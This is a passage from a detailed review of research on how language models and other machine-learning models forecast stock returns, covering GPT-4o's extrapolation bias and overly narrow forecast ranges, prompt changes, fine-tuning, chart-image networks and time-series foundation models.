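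A crash could also affect the two samples differently. All the executives in one quarterly survey were forecasting the same number, so a crash could make hundreds of ranges wrong at once, whereas GPT-4o's forecasts covered 50 months spread over almost a century. The survey decade included the 2008 financial crisis, although McGraw Hill notes that the ranges were too narrow in calmer periods too. The model was given years of past returns, while the survey asked executives for their own views. A fair comparison would give people and the model the same table of returns.

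Hartzmark and Sussman (2024), in *Eliciting Expectations*, came closer to those conditions by giving people a known distribution of returns. Participants could tell which of two assets had the higher average or the larger swings. But when asked directly for an average, they greatly overestimated it, and the ranges they gave did not reliably reflect volatility. Chen and colleagues add that those ranges changed little when the requested confidence level changed, whereas GPT-4o's widened clearly.

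### Asking for the whole distribution

People in the Hartzmark and Sussman study gave more accurate averages when they built a full distribution instead of naming a single number. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, asking it to distribute 100 percentage points of probability among nine bins of possible returns, from a loss of more than 30% to a gain of at least 30%.

The method did not remove the optimism, as GPT-4o still gave bins with positive returns more probability than the historical data justified. The researchers report the average probability for each bin but not the expected return these probabilities imply, so it is unclear whether the bias was larger or smaller than the 0.6 points in the main test.

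They also tried four changes to the original prompt. Three added a general instruction. The fourth rewrote the prompt using Hartzmark and Sussman's findings and told the model to imagine a full histogram of outcomes before answering.

| Change to the prompt | Forecast minus historical mean (points) | Outcomes inside 80% range | Outcomes above range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 69.3% | 19.3% |
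| Think step by step | 0.56 | 71.9% | 18.0% |
| Apply an appropriate model | 0.87 | 69.8% | 18.5% |
| Avoid human biases | 0.58 | 70.5% | 18.1% |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.74 | 70.7% | 17.5% |

None of the changes came close to the 78% that the historical percentiles achieved. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but it was only 2.6 points better than the original prompt, and half of that gain came from the lower bound, which was already about right. The rewritten prompt raised both bounds but made the average range slightly narrower. Its wording may not have helped, because it suggested a histogram "from –20% to +20%", which is symmetric around zero and leaves out gains above 20%. About one in twenty of the actual returns were above 20%.

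An investor who wants a range for next month's return would therefore do better to calculate percentiles of past returns in a spreadsheet than to ask GPT-4o.

### Newer models

More recent studies also find optimism and narrow ranges, but none repeats this experiment with a current model. The closest study of optimism is *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It gave models tools for looking up prices, indicators and news, then asked them to forecast the returns of S&P 500 stocks over periods from one day to about six months. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted gains in 69% to 70% of 396 tasks, but only 51% of the returns were positive.

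Predicting more gains than actually occur can be reasonable. If every stock has a slightly positive expected return, the best forecast for each one is a gain, even though almost half will fall. Here the imbalance is stronger evidence of error, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the available evidence supported the later move, so in about half of them the evidence should have pointed to a loss.

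The second weakness listed in the same study is that predicted moves were too small, with the median forecast 37% to 44% of the size of the actual move. But an expected return should normally be much smaller than the actual one, since most of a stock's movement is unpredictable. GPT-4o's median forecast of 2.1% was also only about a third of a typical monthly move in its sample, and it was still too high. Guo and colleagues score forecasts by how closely they match the size of the move, which favors forecasts larger than the expected return.

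The best recent evidence on ranges comes from questions about quantities other than stock returns. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the year's silver shortage, and let them search news articles. The share of ranges that contained the answer was lowest for DeepSeek v3.2, at 61.5%, and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 79.1%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. For the three models tested at several confidence levels, this share fell further below the stated level as that level rose, as it did for GPT-4o on stocks.

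In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found an even larger shortfall on estimation questions, where 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time. They propose that models behave as if they sample from the middle of a distribution and ignore its tails. That would explain why ranges fall further short at high confidence levels, but not why GPT-4o's stock ranges failed on only one side.

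There are still few direct tests on financial series. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) proposes scoring 80% ranges for stock returns with the Winkler score, which is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. A 20-point range that misses by 3 points scores 50, while a 30-point range that contains the outcome scores 30. Adding the width prevents a forecaster from doing well with absurdly wide ranges. But the pilot has only 33 forecasts, for three stocks on one day, and the paper draws no conclusions from it about which models are better.

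Models built for numerical series can be badly calibrated too. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) tested one such model, TimesFM, on American stocks. Between 40% and 44% of outcomes fell below a bound that only 5% should have fallen below.

Users can correct narrow ranges if they have a record of past misses. Epstein and colleagues adjusted their models' ranges in this way and reached the intended 99%. For GPT-4o's stock forecasts, users would have to correct the upper and lower bounds separately, because the lower bound needs almost no change.

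## Whether the prompt, the model or the data changes the result

GPT-4o's tendency to extrapolate could depend on the wording of the question, the choice of model or the kind of data supplied. Chen and colleagues varied all three, but mostly when asking for forecasts of the whole US stock market rather than in the contests. The market task needs only one series of returns per question and is easier to repeat with changes.

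### Forecasting the whole market

The researchers gave GPT-4o the last 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked whether the market would go up (bullish), stay the same (neutral) or go down (bearish) over the next six months. They scored these answers as 1, 0 and -1. They compared 438 monthly forecasts, from July 1987 to June 2024, with a survey in which the American Association of Individual Investors asks its members the same question. The survey score is the share of bullish members minus the share of bearish ones, so it also runs from -1 to 1.

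The coefficient on the latest month's return was 9.17 for GPT-4o and 1.42 for the survey. When that return was ten percentage points higher, GPT-4o's score was 0.92 higher on average, almost the full step from neutral to bullish, while the survey score was 0.14 higher. Part of this gap arises because the survey score varies little overall. Relative to the usual variation in each score, GPT-4o's response was about 1.6 times as strong as the investors'.

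GPT-4o also spread its weight over more of the year than the survey respondents did. The latest month made up 23% of the total weight for the model and 32% for the respondents. In the stock contests, the latest week made up 74% for the model and 41% for people, so GPT-4o does not always focus more on the latest return than people do. The two tasks differ in horizon, period length and number of series, any of which could explain the change.

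Past returns barely predicted the market's later returns. In a regression of the following six months' return on past returns, the latest month's coefficient was 0.01, none of the twelve coefficients was statistically significant, and together they explained 1.2% of the variation. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overextrapolates here too. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small effect, such as an extra one or two percentage points over six months after a month that was ten points better, but nothing in the data supports switching from neutral to bullish because of one good month.

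With the average return and volatility in this sample, the index would rise in about two-thirds of six-month periods, so a forecaster who saw no pattern in past returns should have answered "bullish" every time. GPT-4o answered "bullish" roughly half the time and "bearish" about one time in seven. The study does not report how many of the answers were right.

### Four changes to the prompt

Chen and colleagues then tried four changes to make the market forecasts less extrapolative. Three were the general instructions they also used for return ranges. For the fourth, they gave GPT-4o the original prompt and a 2014 study of investors' expectations by Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, and asked it to write a better prompt. The new prompt included a warning that investors often expect trends to continue and are usually wrong, and an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern was likely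 to reverse or persist.

| Change to the prompt | Coefficient on latest month | Sum of all twelve coefficients | Latest month's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.17 | 40.2 | 23% |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 37.2 | 24% |
| Apply an appropriate model | 7.61 | 37.6 | 20% |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 32.7 | 29% |
| Summary of research on extrapolation | 6.21 | 30.7 | 20% |

The research summary worked best, lowering the coefficient on the latest month by about a third, a drop too large to be noise. The drop from asking for a model is borderline, and the other two changes in that coefficient are well within the margin of error.

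The general warning about biases reduced the sum of all twelve coefficients by 19%, compared with 24% for the research summary. The entire reduction came from older months, so GPT-4o relied more heavily on the latest return than it did without the warning.

The experiment may not have properly tested "Think step by step", because the prompt asked for output containing only a prediction and a confidence level. GPT-4o may therefore have answered without writing out any steps. The same problem affects the instruction to apply a model, since the output format left no room for a calculation.

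Even the best prompt, which nearly told the model what was wrong with its answer, left all twelve coefficients positive and significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that users need to know the specific bias in advance to correct it, but a user who knows that past returns barely predict the market has little reason to ask for a forecast based on them. The researchers did not try these prompts in the stock-ranking contests.

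Giving models research summaries can also make their answers worse. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models a summary of a famous paper on how people misjudge risky choices and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about such choices, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. A single sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs, but by only 3.3 points, and the evidence for that gain was weak.

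Prompts had clearer effects in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which tested 14 recent models in a simulated market, usually with 20 copies of one model trading a single asset with each other. The asset paid an average of 0.7 units per period and cash earned 5%, so the asset was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 units throughout. The models still based their price forecasts disproportionately on recent returns. Prompts designed to suppress particular biases made price bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts designed to strengthen those biases made bubbles larger.

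This shows that prompts can change how models trade, but bubble size is a different measure from a lag coefficient. The traders in this market also set the price themselves. If most of them expect a rise to continue and buy, the price may well keep rising, so extrapolating can be a good forecast for a while, whereas one user's prompt does not move the S&P 500.

### Other models and more reasoning

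Chen and colleagues put the original market question to three other models: OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. o1-preview is an early reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering.

| Forecaster | Coefficient on latest month | Latest month's share of total weight | Variation explained by past returns | Correlation with GPT-4o |
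|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.17 | 23% | 69% | |
| o1-preview | 8.94 | 28% | 53% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.64 | 31% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.04 | 40% | 59% | 0.67 |
| Investor survey | 1.42 | 32% | 19% | 0.41 |

All four models became more bullish after good months. Chen and colleagues call the models' coefficients very similar, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest of the four, responded about 30% more strongly to the latest month's return than GPT-4o did and responded little to returns more than three months old.

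The high correlations mostly reflect this shared habit. A rough calculation from the coefficients suggests that the models' responses to the same twelve returns alone would produce correlations of 0.57 to 0.64. The correlations apply only to market calls. Chen and colleagues did not enter the other models in the stock-ranking contests, so it is unknown whether those models would also nearly copy last week's order.

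The result for o1-preview suggests that reasoning before answering does little to prevent extrapolation. Two more recent studies varied the amount of reasoning directly, but neither measured extrapolation. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024 at different reasoning-effort settings. In one version, the models saw only numbers for unnamed stocks, including past returns over periods from one day to a year. The researchers bought the ten stocks with the highest scores, sold short the ten with the lowest, and deducted trading costs.

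Raising the reasoning setting from its lowest level to "low" raised the daily return by 6.2 basis points for DeepSeek-Flash, 3.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.8 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but all three gains are indistinguishable from zero. When Chen and Wang repeated the task three times on 48 of the days, the average effect was slightly negative for DeepSeek and GPT. The study found no dependable advantage from more reasoning, though the ranges of uncertainty are wide enough to include useful gains.

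Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning reduces six other biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The test compared seven models from four companies on 30 management decisions. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested for it, though five are too few to rule out luck. As with extrapolation, a prompt aimed at one known error looked more promising than asking the model to think more.

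### Are larger and newer models more rational?

Bini and colleagues are more positive about model progress. They asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, repeating each question 100 times. The questions came from classic psychology experiments and tested for errors such as ignoring how common something is, or expecting a run of heads to make tails more likely. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Newer and larger models generally did better at other companies too, although the largest Llama 3 model tested gave mostly rational answers to only five.

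These questions are a weak guide to forecasting, since they come from famous papers and a model with more training data may have memorised the answers. Bini and colleagues also ran a forecasting task with newly simulated numbers, which models could not have memorised. Six models received a chart of 40 values from a random process and forecast the next values. The researchers then calculated the persistence implied by each model's forecasts, meaning how much of the current departure from the average would remain in the next period.

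GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence when they forecast one period ahead. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash expected too much persistence, as people do. Bini and colleagues interpret this as a difference between large and small models, and class GPT-4o as small. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o made worse forecasts than GPT-4 even though it is newer and scores higher on a standard test of knowledge.

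The better models also lost their advantage when the task changed. They overestimated persistence when forecasting five periods ahead, and also when forecasting one period ahead if the prompt described the process with its equation. That information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

The problem with longer forecasts may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in the market test, which asked about the next six months. The stock contests asked about a single week, so a model as good at one-step forecasts as GPT-4 was might extrapolate less in them than GPT-4o did, but nobody has reported testing this.

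### Letting the model run code

A model that can run code could measure whether a series trends before making a forecast. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) compared open models that read the raw numbers with models that could analyse them in Python. Using code made the answers more accurate overall. Models without code mostly failed because they had no workable method, while those with code more often failed by misinterpreting their own calculations.

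Other systems use specialised software to make the forecast. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026), a survey of 47 papers, reports that language models using strong forecasting models are becoming competitive with the best methods on recent leaderboards. In these systems, forecast quality depends largely on the specialised model.

Neither source tests whether code reduces extrapolation from stock returns. Calculations from only twelve returns are also imprecise. If the returns are unrelated, an estimate of their autocorrelation (the correlation between each value and the one before it) will typically be off by about 0.3 through chance, so a model with code could easily find a trend that isn't there.

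### Data with and without trends

Autocorrelation determines how much extrapolation is justified. Suppose a market gains 1% in an average month and has just gained 5%, four percentage points more than usual. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, the best forecast for the next month is 1% + 0.6 × 4 points = 3.4%. With an autocorrelation of zero, the best forecast is 1%, and with -0.6 it is a loss of 1.4%.

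Chen and colleagues simulated 12-month series with seven levels of autocorrelation and asked GPT-4o the same six-month question about each. They made 1,164 series per level, one for each month from 1927 to 2023, and matched each series' average and volatility to those of the real market over the preceding year. The table shows the model's coefficients alongside the best forecasts after the 5% month in the example.

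| Autocorrelation | Best forecast for next month | Effect of the 5% month on the next six months' total | GPT-4o's coefficient on latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.9 | -2.6% | -0.9 points | 5.87 |
| -0.6 | -1.4% | -1.4 points | 6.26 |
| -0.3 | -0.2% | -0.9 points | 6.83 |
| 0 | 1.0% | none | 6.43 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | +1.7 points | 6.70 |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | +5.7 points | 6.54 |
| 0.9 | 4.6% | +16.9 points | 6.58 |

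GPT-4o's response barely changed, even though a good month should have made it much more optimistic at the bottom of the table and slightly less optimistic at the top. With only 12 returns, it could hardly have distinguished the middle rows from each other. But the extremes are easy to distinguish, because returns at -0.9 jump above and below the average almost every month, while returns at 0.9 drift slowly.

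The design gives GPT-4o one good reason to respond to past returns. Each series used the average return of a different year, so one with high returns probably had a high underlying average, which would justify some optimism about the next six months. But that reason applies equally to all twelve months. Even when returns had zero autocorrelation, GPT-4o gave the latest month almost three times the average weight of the others.

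Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o, like people, overreacted most to the least persistent series. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o shows this pattern because it extrapolates by nearly the same amount for every series, which produces a larger error when the series is less persistent. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o and people overreact for the same reason.

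### Where the habit may come from

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to extrapolate to training text, which is full of investors' habits of thought. The tendency persists even though GPT-4o lists extrapolation when asked which mistakes investors make with past returns. Gao and colleagues add that people who rate a model's answers during training may reinforce the tendency if they extrapolate too.

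GPT-4o's explanations seem to support this account. The researchers asked it to justify each of its 438 market forecasts, then used another prompt to summarise the answers. The main reason it gave was a recent run of positive returns, described in phrases common in market commentary, such as "upward momentum". But a model can produce a plausible justification that had little to do with its answer. The second prompt also asked for only the most significant reason, so the summary could have left out others.

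A more general tendency to continue recent patterns would explain most of the same results. It fits the nearly constant response to simulated returns and the cash-flow test, in which a different label changed little. A forecasting task by Bini and colleagues is stronger evidence because it had no financial label. They described the numbers only as coming from a "stable random process", and GPT-4o still overestimated their persistence. Stock-market wording may strengthen this tendency but doesn't seem necessary for it.

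This tendency could come from ordinary data. Many series that people write about, such as populations, prices and temperatures, change slowly, so the latest value is a good guide to the next one. Stock returns are unusual because the latest return is almost no guide to the next. A model could learn a rule that works for most series and misapply it to returns without copying any investor's mistake, although none of these studies tests this directly.

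The models' behaviour also fits poorly with simple copying of people. GPT-4o weighted recent returns more heavily than people did in the contests and less heavily in the market test, and it reacted to return charts in the opposite way from people. In Kraishan's study, anchoring was the only one of six biases that clearly ran in the human direction, and four of the others leaned the opposite way in all seven models. Human text could still be the source of extrapolation in particular, but these results show that a resemblance between a model's error and a human one is not enough to establish where the error came from.

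Two experiments would help narrow down the cause. Researchers could give a model the same numbers labelled as stock returns, as daily temperatures and as the output of a random number generator, to measure how much the financial setting adds. They could also compare a model's forecasts before and after its training on human ratings, to test whether the ratings strengthen the habit.

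## Models trained on return data

GPT-4o may have ranked stocks poorly because it used the past returns badly, or because the returns contained almost nothing useful. Models trained on past returns help distinguish between these explanations, because they can learn from millions of examples what usually followed a given history.

### Retraining a chat model

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, the open chat model whose monthly forecasts extrapolated much as GPT-4o's rankings did. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Each example paired a series of past values with the correct answer.

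Changing all 32 billion parameters would have been expensive and could have damaged the model's other abilities. The researchers instead used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, x, which the model repeatedly multiplies by large tables of learned numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ alone and adds a small correction to its output h:

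h = W₀x + BAx

Matrix A compresses x into a much shorter list of r numbers, and matrix B expands that list back to full length. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. If W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while A and B with r = 8 contain 80,000 in total, or 0.3% as many. After training, the product BA can be added to W₀, so the new model runs as fast as the old one. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

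### A test with known answers

The first test used simulated series, for which the best possible forecast is known. Each value equalled the previous value multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, the persistence, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast is therefore the latest value times the persistence, so it is always 0 when the persistence is 0.

Qwen saw 40 values and forecast the next two. When one more value arrived, it forecast again, so there were two forecasts of the same future value, one made before the new information and one after. Gao and colleagues then fitted this equation:

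actual value − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If b is negative, the model overreacts to news. For series with zero persistence, b was -0.456, so when the model raised a forecast by 10, the actual value tended to fall short of the new forecast by about 4.6. b changed little when the model was told that it was a sophisticated rational investor (-0.472) or given a paragraph explaining extrapolation and warning against it (-0.438). The warning helped more with persistent series.

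The researchers made about 30,000 fine-tuning examples from new simulated series, using the mathematically best forecasts as answers. After fine-tuning, b was -0.073 at zero persistence and statistically indistinguishable from zero at all six levels of persistence they tested.

At zero persistence, the original model's forecasts for the next period had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series. Training reduced this to 4.0, much closer to the ideal of zero. The trained model's forecasts for two periods ahead were less successful, averaging 6.0 when the right answer was still zero, so the model had learned the rule only in part.

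### Correcting the stock forecasts

Real stocks have no known best forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained the model to predict the actual return in the following month. Each return is mostly luck, but over many examples the luck should largely cancel and leave the typical outcome. They trained the model on returns of S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2011 and used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop, because a model trained too long starts to memorise the luck. The test covered 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024.

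The table shows the lag coefficients of each version's forecasts, with those of the actual returns in the bottom row. The last column shows how much higher the actual return was when the forecast was one percentage point higher. It would be 1 for a well-scaled forecast and 0 for a useless one.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Latest month | Month before | Eleven months before the latest | Actual return per point of forecast |
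|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.394 | 0.111 | 0.025 | -0.074 |
| Told to be rational | 0.430 | 0.138 | 0.029 | -0.068 |
| Warned about extrapolation | 0.234 | 0.070 | -0.001 | -0.098 |
| Fine-tuned | -0.120 | -0.062 | -0.005 | 0.136 |
| Actual returns | -0.048 | -0.020 | -0.019 | |

As with GPT-4o, a specific warning helped somewhat, but a general instruction did not. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. It turned every reported coefficient negative, meaning the model now predicted that last month's winners would do worse.

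The fine-tuned model also overstated the reversal, forecasting one two and a half times as strong as the one that occurred. The coefficient on the latest month's actual return is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, about -0.10 to 0.00, excludes the model's -0.120. Reversal may have been stronger in the training years than in the test years, or the model may have fit some of the chance patterns in its training examples.

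Training also made the forecasts too optimistic. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as the actual returns, but the fine-tuned model's averaged 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this. One possible cause is that they used the model's most likely answer, which can differ from the probability-weighted average of its possible answers.

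### Less bias, but how much skill?

The last column of the table matters more to an investor than the lag coefficients, because a forecaster who always predicts 1% has no extrapolation bias but also no ability to rank stocks. That column improved from -0.074 to 0.136. The new figure is 2.26 times its standard error, so it is significant at the 5% level.

The relation was still very weak. The forecasts explained 0.1% of the variation in returns, a correlation of about 0.03. They also differed from one another about seven times too much: a stock forecast to return one percentage point more than usual returned only 0.14 points more. Even a relation this weak could be valuable if it is real. By a rough calculation from the published figures, buying the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the fifth with the lowest would have earned 0.5% to 1% a month before costs.

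One reason to doubt the estimate is that the regression measures each return against the stock's own average over the whole test period, which nobody could have known in advance. That average includes the latest month, so a month above it tends to be followed by months slightly below it even if returns are random. This favors any model that predicts reversals. When Gao and colleagues dropped the adjustment for the two prompted versions, the estimates shrank by more than half, to -0.029 and -0.039, and neither was distinguishable from zero. They report no such check for the fine-tuned model, and no test of a portfolio, its profits or its trading costs. Their results show that training can remove extrapolation, but are weak evidence that it can teach a chat model to pick stocks.

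### Networks trained on price charts

The best-known success in forecasting returns from past prices came from image models much smaller than language models. In *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends* (2021; journal version 2023), Jiang, Kelly and Xiu trained convolutional neural networks on images of price charts. These networks slide many small filters across an image to detect local shapes, such as a jump or a slope, and later layers combine the filters' outputs into a forecast.

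*How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?* (Dixon and Zeng, 2024) describes and replicates a network that predicts returns from images of price charts. Each chart is a small black-and-white image covering 5, 20 or 60 trading days, with daily prices, a moving average and trading volume. The 5-day version is 32 pixels high and 15 wide. Prices are stretched to fill the image, so it shows the shape of the recent price path but not the price level. Dixon and Zeng trained the network on charts from 1993 to 2000 to estimate the probability that a stock's next return would be positive. They then tested it, without further training, on US stocks from 2001 to 2019. Each week they bought the tenth of stocks with the highest probabilities and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

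Researchers usually judge such strategies by the annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The US stock market has historically had a ratio of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The table compares the 5-day network with a plain weekly reversal strategy. Equal weighting puts the same amount into every stock, while value weighting invests in proportion to company size.

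| Strategy | Return a year, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Return a year, value-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart network | 80% | 7.18 | 23% | 1.57 |
| Plain weekly reversal | 59% | 3.15 | 25% | 1.10 |

These figures, all before trading costs, closely match the original ones. They show that past prices contained information about the next week, and that a trained model could extract more of it than a simple rule. The advantage was much smaller with value weighting, which gives large companies more weight. The network then earned slightly less than plain reversal, although its returns were steadier. An advantage also remained over longer holding periods. LeCompte's *Machine-assisted Stock Price Pattern Analysis* reports Sharpe ratios of up to 2.5 for equal-weighted portfolios held for a month, compared with 1.3 for momentum and reversal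 strategies.

### What the networks learned

Jiang and colleagues describe the patterns as largely distinct from known signals such as momentum and reversal. Dixon and Zeng found a closer connection to such signals. The stocks their network rated highest had lost about 4% on average in the previous week, and those it rated lowest had gained about 2%. GPT-4o did the opposite and ranked the previous week's winners highest.

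Four simple measures of a chart, such as how far the last closing price departs from earlier ones, explained 31% of the variation in the network's weekly forecasts and 73% of the variation in the strategy's returns. This helps reconcile the two accounts, because most of the variation in returns comes from patterns that resemble reversal, even though much of the variation in forecasts comes from unfamiliar ones.

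The network went beyond plain reversal. About a quarter of the stocks it rated highest had risen in the previous week, and their charts typically showed a steady climb with a small dip on the last day. It seems to have learned that whether a rise continues depends on the most recent price moves.

The importance of the last closing price is also a reason for caution, because closing prices have the distortion that Lehmann tried to avoid. A network could learn to spot stocks that closed at the dealers' lower price, but an investor could not earn their apparent recovery because buyers pay the dealers' higher price.

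### Small companies and trading costs

In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network for 20-day charts and extended the test to 2025. With equal weighting, the strategy earned 61% a year before trading costs and 29% after costs of 0.1% per trade for the largest companies and 0.2% for the others. The difference implies that the strategy replaced roughly three-quarters of its positions every week.

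They also built a stronger model from DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary images with no financial data. For each stock, it finds the 1,000 most similar past charts, from any company, and uses the average return that followed them as the forecast. Without financial training, this strategy earned 26% a year before costs and lost 6% after costs. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on charts from 1993 to 1999, so that it treated two charts as similar if similar returns had followed them. This raised the strategy's annual return to 85% before costs and 55% after costs.

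This model again favoured recent losers, but about half of the return remained after adjusting for short-term reversal, momentum and the earlier network. Reversal therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole return.

The gap in returns between the highest-rated and lowest-rated stocks was 127% a year among the smallest fifth of companies and 13% among the largest fifth. The 13% figure is the relevant one for judging GPT-4o, because the stock-ranking contests mostly used large companies. Trading costs would probably have used up most or all of that profit. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that costs took 30 percentage points a year from their main strategy, and even if each trade in large companies cost half as much, costs would still take about 15 points.

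A model this good might have gone undetected in the contests. A gap of 13% a year is about 5 basis points a day, or 0.65 basis points per place in the ranking. The standard error in the main test of GPT-4o was 0.34 basis points per place, so an equally skilled entrant would have had only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. The contests can show that GPT-4o lacked a large advantage, but probably no model could have gained one from these companies' past prices.

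Similar methods have worked in China. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, trained a network on 20-day charts of 1,707 stocks and tested it from 2021 to 2025. Trading on its predictions remained profitable at costs of up to 0.1% per trade. Trading on the predictions of three models that received the same prices as numbers was also profitable before costs, so the predictability did not depend on images. Adding popular technical indicators, such as moving averages and momentum measures, did not systematically improve the results.

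### General forecasting models

Time-series foundation models are trained on huge collections of number series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. Their design is adapted from language models. Amazon's Chronos divides each value by the average absolute size of the recent values and assigns the result to one of many bins, which serve as tokens. The model then predicts the next token. Google's TimesFM does not use bins and processes short stretches of consecutive values.

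Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested both on daily US stock returns from 2001 to 2023. The models forecast the next day's return from the returns of between 5 and 512 past trading days. Each day, the researchers bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. The main benchmark was CatBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It was trained only on past returns.

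They scored the size of the forecast errors with this measure:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared returns)

Forecasting zero every day scores 0%, so a negative score is worse than forecasting zero. The table shows the results with equal weighting and no trading costs. The last two rows show smaller versions that the researchers trained from scratch on US stock returns.

| Model | R², 512 days of history | Sharpe ratio, 21 days of history | Sharpe ratio, 512 days of history |
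|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | -0.03% | 6.72 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as released | -1.37% | -2.52 | 2.92 |
| TimesFM, as released | -2.80% | -3.61 | -0.18 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on returns | -1.89% | -0.25 | -0.32 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned on returns | -146.79% | -1.67 | -0.73 |
| Chronos, trained only on returns | -0.59% | 2.56 | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, trained only on returns | -14.75% | 1.23 | 3.61 |

Even CatBoost's forecasts were slightly less accurate than forecasting zero, but its rankings were very profitable before costs. This is possible because forecasts that are all too far from zero can still put the stocks in a useful order. In an extreme case, Toto, another released model, had an R² of -110.78% but a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with 512 days of history.

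With 21 days of history, the Sharpe ratios were too far below zero to be luck, so the rankings contained information but were upside down. Rahimikia and colleagues say this is consistent with the models extrapolating recent returns when daily returns tend to reverse. Chronos and TimesFM seem to make the same mistake as chat models, even though they learned mostly from non-financial number series rather than investors' commentary. This supports the idea that models can learn to extrapolate from ordinary data.

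Fine-tuning Chronos with 21 days of history removed most of this error, but here too removing a bias did not by itself create skill, and the strategy earned almost nothing. With 512 days, fine-tuning eliminated the profit that the released model had made. The researchers used the developers' recommended settings, and other settings might have worked better.

Models trained from scratch on returns did much better, although they had far fewer parameters than the released ones. More data improved some of them further. A small TimesFM trained on global returns and company data reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39. Replacing the company data with artificial random curves gave almost the same ratio, 7.07, so much of the benefit may have come from the amount and variety of the data.

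Most of the profit again came from small companies. With 512 days of history, CatBoost earned 126% a year among the smallest quarter of companies and 1.4% among the largest quarter. A version of Chronos trained only on returns earned 7.4% among the largest. When Rahimikia and colleagues deducted 0.2% a day for costs, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio fell to -0.47, and the highest among their models was 0.06. This deduction is harsh because it also applies to positions kept from the day before. Both CatBoost and the foundation models performed worse towards the end of the period.

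Some developers now build foundation models specifically for markets. *Kronos* (2025) describes one trained on more than 12 billion candlestick records from over 45 markets, at seven time scales. The model learns prices and trading volume together. Rahimikia and colleagues do not list it among the models they tested, so their results do not show how it would compare with CatBoost on the same stocks.

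### Does learning language first help?

There is little evidence that a chat model's knowledge of language helps it forecast from a list of returns. In the most direct comparison, Chen, Liu and colleagues applied their method of finding similar histories to the same 20 days of data in three forms. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.81 when the untrained image network compared charts, 2.47 when the method compared the raw numbers, and 1.42 when a language model called ChronoBERT compared the numbers written out as text.

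The result comes from one small language model used without training on returns, so a large chat model might do better. Still, it suggests that turning prices into text can make useful similarities harder to find.

The fine-tuned Qwen model does not settle the question either, because Gao and colleagues did not train a simpler model on the same data. A linear regression with twelve lag coefficients, fitted to returns from 2001 to 2011, could also have learned to predict a mild reversal. If it predicted the later returns as well as Qwen did, Qwen's 32 billion parameters and knowledge of language would have added nothing to the forecasts.

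## Tests on returns the model cannot have seen

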